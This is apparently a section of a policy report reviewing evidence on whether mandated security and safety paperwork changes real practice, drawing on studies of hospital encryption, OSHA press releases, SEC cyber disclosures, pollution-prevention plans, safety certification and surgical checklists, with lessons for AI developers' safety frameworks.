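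"Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data" linked hospitals' use of encryption software to an increase in publicized data losses from lost equipment and fraud by insiders, whom encryption often doesn't stop. The paper suggests that encryption made people careless. In one case, a thief took a laptop with the records of 28,400 patients from a nurse's car, and the nurse had kept the username and password with it. Hospitals that bought the software for a legal advantage may also have installed it less thoroughly than those that wanted to protect patients. Under a blanket exemption for encrypted data, a hospital could skip notifying patients of a breach even if the key was lost along with the data.

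The study's main weakness is its outcome measure, a list of publicized losses that volunteers compiled from news reports and official records. A lost laptop counted the same whether or not anyone could read its data, so encryption could have reduced harm to patients even while publicized losses rose. The hospital survey recorded only whether a hospital used encryption, so one that encrypted a single database looked the same as one that encrypted everything. The 1.5-point estimate also depends heavily on the statistical model, since an earlier linear version gave effects that Miller and Tucker considered implausibly large. The study provides better evidence that a legal reward can spread a visible security measure than that the measure made hospitals less safe.

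### Press releases about workplace violations

In May 2009 OSHA told most of its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Employers didn't know about the cutoff. A firm with a $39,000 penalty was probably much like one with a $41,000 penalty, so whether a firm near the cutoff appeared in the local newspaper was partly luck.

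Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used this luck to measure the effect on other employers. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within about three miles. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to prevent as many violations as one press release. His 2022 slides of the same title report improvements up to 50 kilometers away.

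In Johnson's 2017 draft, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points, because regional offices often ignored the rule. A press release prevented an estimated 1.7 violations per later inspection, which implies a smaller raw difference, roughly half a violation, between neighbors of firms just above and just below the cutoff. Dividing the raw difference by the change in probability is a standard correction, but it also magnifies any error. The estimate of how many inspections have the same effect as one press release is also sensitive, since the draft put it at "at least 40."

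OSHA finds violations only where it inspects, and a press release might change which workers complain and so which sites get inspected. Johnson therefore relied on inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. Serious accidents also became less common nearby, and employers can't easily hide a death. The policy is also useful to study because, as Heese and Leonelli (2025) point out in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, it didn't come with rewards for whistleblowers or new protections against retaliation, while most new laws change several things at once.

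Employers improved only where labor unions were strong. Johnson argues that workers used the bad publicity to demand safer conditions, and needed bargaining power to do so. The result may not carry over to AI, because a patient harmed by a bad summary has no comparable way to pressure the hospital or the developer.

### Cybersecurity reports to investors

In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, began requiring public companies to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risk and to report important incidents promptly. The annual description is closer to a developer's safety framework, and the incident report is closer to a breach notice.

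In *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (2026), Elina Haapamäki and Jukka Sihvonen analyzed 3,440 of the first annual descriptions. According to the University of Vaasa, where Haapamäki works, the descriptions varied in quality, and investors and stock analysts didn't react to them. The university says the main benefits were inside the companies, which documented more and made cyber risks more visible to senior managers. That is plausible, but filings and share prices are only indirect evidence of what managers notice.

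Incident reports seem to have given investors more information. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), a University of Washington doctoral thesis, found that companies filed quickly after discovering an incident, and that share prices reacted more strongly to these reports than to other breach disclosures, even after allowing for the severity of the incident. It also found that the first reports, though prompt, were shorter and less specific than before.

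Share prices reflect what investors expect to lose, which may be little if most of the harm falls on customers. Neither study measured whether companies became more secure. The rule also applied to nearly all public companies within a few months, so there are few similar companies not subject to it for comparison.

### Required and voluntary security in hospitals

American hospitals answer detailed surveys about their security software and must disclose many breaches, so researchers can compare security measures that hospitals chose with those they were required to adopt.

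Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, studied whether hospitals bought security controls before or after a failure. (This is M. Eric Johnson, not the author of the press-release study.) Hospitals that invested beforehand had fewer later failures, while investment after a failure had no clear effect. Legal pressure reduced the benefit of investing early, by nearly four-fifths in the analysis that used estimated dollar amounts. Kwon and Johnson conclude that voluntary investments do more good than involuntary ones.

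The results are also consistent with a more favorable view of the law. Legal pressure was associated with a much lower rate of failure. A hospital that has already closed its obvious gaps because of a law has less to gain from its next purchase, even if none of the earlier effort was wasted. The estimated reduction in the benefit is uncertain, at about 1.9 times its standard error. Hospitals that buy security before they need it probably also have more careful managers, although Kwon and Johnson tried to correct for this.

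An earlier study by the same pair, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), used data from 243 hospitals. Compliance improved actual security at hospitals with less mature security operations but made no difference at those with mature ones. This fits the view of the security chiefs who told interviewers that rules raise the minimum standard. However, the study measured compliance by the hospitals' own perception of it.

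#### Attestation for federal money

Under the "meaningful use" program, the US government paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records if they attested that they met a list of requirements. The first version of the list had only one measure for privacy and security, which required hospitals to conduct or review a security risk analysis and make updates as necessary (IAPP, 2010). A hospital could meet this requirement by searching thoroughly for weaknesses or by just filling out a form.

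Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that didn't and compared how their breaches changed. External breaches fell at first, but the improvement didn't continue into the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later. Malicious breaches by insiders showed no link to attestation.

Attesting hospitals were also putting more of their records into electronic form. Staff learning a new system make mistakes, so the early rise in accidents may have nothing to do with the risk analysis, and the later fall could likewise come from practice. The study tests the money, software and paperwork together, and matching can't separate their effects.

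#### Symbolic and substantive adoption

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) asked whether some hospitals buy security technology mainly for show. They studied more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013, and used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups with different patterns of breaches over time. One group, which they call symbolic adopters, contained more hospitals that were small, old, for-profit or unconnected to a medical school. Security technology was less effective in this group, and across the whole sample, buying more of it did not by itself reduce breaches.

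This looks like the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, with software as the symbolic gesture. But the evidence that adoption was symbolic comes from a model of hospitals' characteristics and breach records, and nobody visited the hospitals to see whether staff used the software. A small hospital might get less from the same software because it can't afford a specialist to run it. A grant for staff would help that hospital more than urging it to take security seriously.

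### Pollution-prevention plans

The strongest evidence that compulsory paperwork can change operations comes from American factories. In the 1990s, several states began requiring plants that used toxic chemicals to study their production processes and write plans for using or releasing less of them. Massachusetts, for example, requires a state-certified planner to approve the plan, but doesn't require the plant to carry it out.

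Coglianese and Nash (2006) call such rules management-based, because they focus on how a firm manages a risk. Bennear explains that these rules specify neither the method of reducing risk nor the result. They are suitable when the regulator doesn't understand a problem well enough to prescribe a solution. Computer security may be such a problem, since Romanosky complains that the field has failed to identify which controls work best.

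Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared about 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without planning laws. Plants under these laws had larger reductions in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to take up source reduction, which means changing a process so that it creates less waste, for instance by replacing a solvent or fixing a leaking valve. This second result is particularly useful because it measures engineering activity and not just its outcome.

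Some plants may have been neglecting changes that were in their own interest. A plant that uses less solvent spends less on buying and disposing of it. If managers made such changes after a law required them only to look for options, they had probably overlooked some savings. They may also have acted because they feared that regulators or neighbors would notice an ambitious plan followed by no improvement.

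The evidence has two main weaknesses. First, plants report their own releases to the federal Toxics Release Inventory, and a plant that uses less than a threshold amount of a chemical doesn't have to report it, so some releases can drop out of the data while they continue. Second, states that passed planning laws may also have done other things to reduce pollution, such as offering technical advice. Bennear's method compares changes over time, so it accounts for states that were always cleaner, but not for other policies introduced at the same time as the planning laws.

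A separate study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, used differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programs and also found strong evidence that the programs can affect pollution. According to the study, closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. If inspectors can check the numbers, a plant that has been understating its releases may have to report more even as it pollutes less.

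### Safety certificates

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing workplace safety, since replaced by ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it required organizations to have certain processes but didn't set a maximum number of accidents. Certified factories could be safer because the standard improved them or because safer factories sought certification.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, separated the two explanations. According to their working paper, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, they had records from some of the world's largest certification companies and injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They could therefore check whether establishments had fewer injuries before certification, which would show selection, and whether injuries fell afterwards compared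 with similar establishments, which would suggest improvement.

The researchers found that safer establishments were more likely to seek certification, and that certified establishments then became safer still. Bureau Veritas, a certifier, has publicized these findings, which are good for its business, but they are more credible than a certifier's own statistics because the researchers used government injury data.

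This result is much more favorable to certificates than Edelman's study of website seals was, even though firms generally choose and pay their OHSAS certifiers. Perhaps a factory has more to gain from preventing injuries than a dubious website has from respecting its visitors' privacy.

When a firm chooses when to apply, it is still difficult to separate the effect of the certificate from the effect of whatever led the firm to apply. A new manager who cares about safety might buy better equipment and seek the certificate in the same year, and injuries would then fall even if the certificate did nothing. The government's data also come from injury records that firms fill in themselves, and a firm proud of its certificate might become less likely to record minor injuries.

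### Surgical checklists

A surgical checklist asks the team to confirm basic facts aloud, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported on eight hospitals in eight cities around the world that had introduced the World Health Organization's version. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, deaths within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications fell from 11% to 7%, even though teams didn't follow every item.

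Ontario then pressed all its hospitals to use checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with three months afterwards at 101 hospitals.

| | Eight hospitals, before and after | Ontario, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11% → 7% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

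Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. NEJM Journal Watch reports more than 100,000 procedures in each period, so the difference between the two death rates has a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points from chance alone. The results are compatible with anything from a very slight rise in deaths to a fall of nearly a fifth. They rule out a halving like the one in the eight hospitals, but a fall of 0.06 points, if real, would mean 60 fewer deaths per 100,000 operations, a large benefit for a form that takes a few minutes.

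The earlier study may have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and its hospitals had agreed to take part in research, so their staff knew they were being observed. Patients in Ontario also started with a lower risk of death, which left less room for improvement. But The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* notes that high-risk groups, such as elderly patients, showed no reduction in deaths either.

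Another explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted hospitals' reports of almost perfect compliance. The hospitals were reporting their own compliance, and a completed form doesn't show whether anybody was listening. Longwoods published a critique of the study by Canadian clinicians who were troubled by its methods and feared that it would harm patients. Some of them had helped introduce the checklist across Canada, so they knew how it worked in practice but also had a stake in its success. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) included both possible explanations in the subtitle of *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, "Overpromised or Underdelivered?" The data don't record what happened in the operating room, so they can't show which explanation is right.

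### Who wrote it, who checked it and who looked for faults

These rules differ in ways that might explain why some changed practice and others didn't.

| Document or requirement | Who produces it | Who checks it | Does it force a search for faults? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach notice | The firm, after a failure | Customers and state officials | No | Slightly less identity theft |
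| Encryption exemption | The hospital installs software | Usually nobody, unless data are lost | No | More encryption, no fewer publicized losses |
| OSHA press release | The regulator | An inspector has already visited | Yes, at the publicized site | Fewer violations and accidents nearby |
| Meaningful-use attestation | The hospital | Government auditors, for some hospitals | Yes, on paper | Mixed changes in breaches |
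| Pollution-prevention plan | The plant | Varies by state | Yes | Lower reported releases, more source reduction |
| OHSAS 18001 certificate | The firm | A certifier the firm pays | Yes | Fewer injuries, partly through selection |
| Ontario's surgical checklist | The surgical team | Mostly the hospital itself | Yes, at each operation | No detectable improvement |

Requiring staff to search for faults seems to help but isn't sufficient. Attestation and the checklist both required a search, but staff could complete either form without doing one. A plant's planners had to describe their own production process, which is harder to do without looking at it, and they could often change what they found. A nurse who notices a missing instrument while completing a checklist can fetch it but can't change the hospital's purchasing.

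Independent checking has a less consistent record than the Gujarat experiment might suggest. The press releases, which were based on a regulator's own inspections, had large effects, but OHSAS certification was also followed by improvement, even though firms paid their certifiers. In the better cases, somebody measured an outcome, such as injuries or pounds of chemicals, separately from the document. Managers who wrote a plan and then saw their chemical releases rise would have known that the plan wasn't working.

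There are only seven cases, and they differ in several ways, so nobody can tell which feature mattered most. Hospitals, factories and building sites also differ in how easily they can fix the faults they find. A proper test would require the same document everywhere and vary one feature, for example by having an outsider check half the plans.

California's SB 53 makes AI developers write their own safety frameworks, which are more like pollution-prevention plans than technical standards. Bennear's result is a reason to take them seriously. But a plant's neighbors can look up its reported releases every year, while developers publish no comparable count of failures. Without one, a developer could write a good plan, ignore it and learn nothing from what happens.

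### Whether paperwork and engineering are complements

Bennear's study is the best evidence here that paperwork and engineering can be complements. Plants that had to write plans also did more source reduction, presumably because planning made it easier to find changes worth making.

Kwon and Johnson (2014) found that legal pressure made each voluntary investment less effective at preventing failures. This differs from crowding out, in which legal pressure would lead hospitals to make fewer such investments. A hospital could buy as much security as before and still get less from the last purchase. Miller and Tucker's result could involve substitution between two kinds of protection, if staff who trusted the encryption took less care of their laptops.

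None of these studies recorded what firms spent on paperwork. Most measured outcomes such as thefts, breaches and injuries, which matter more to the public but don't show whether compliance took money from engineering. Kwon and Johnson came closest to measuring spending on security. They multiplied the controls each hospital reported by the organization's size and typical prices, such as $354.50 per user over three years for intrusion detection and $24 for encryption. This method would produce the same estimate for a hospital that carefully configured its software and one that never switched it on.

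Company accounts are unlikely to fill the gap soon. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* finds that firms disclose very little about their cybersecurity spending, despite SEC guidance in 2011 and 2018 and rules in 2023. It suggests that firms may consider it safer not to disclose when they have no evidence that disclosure would benefit them.
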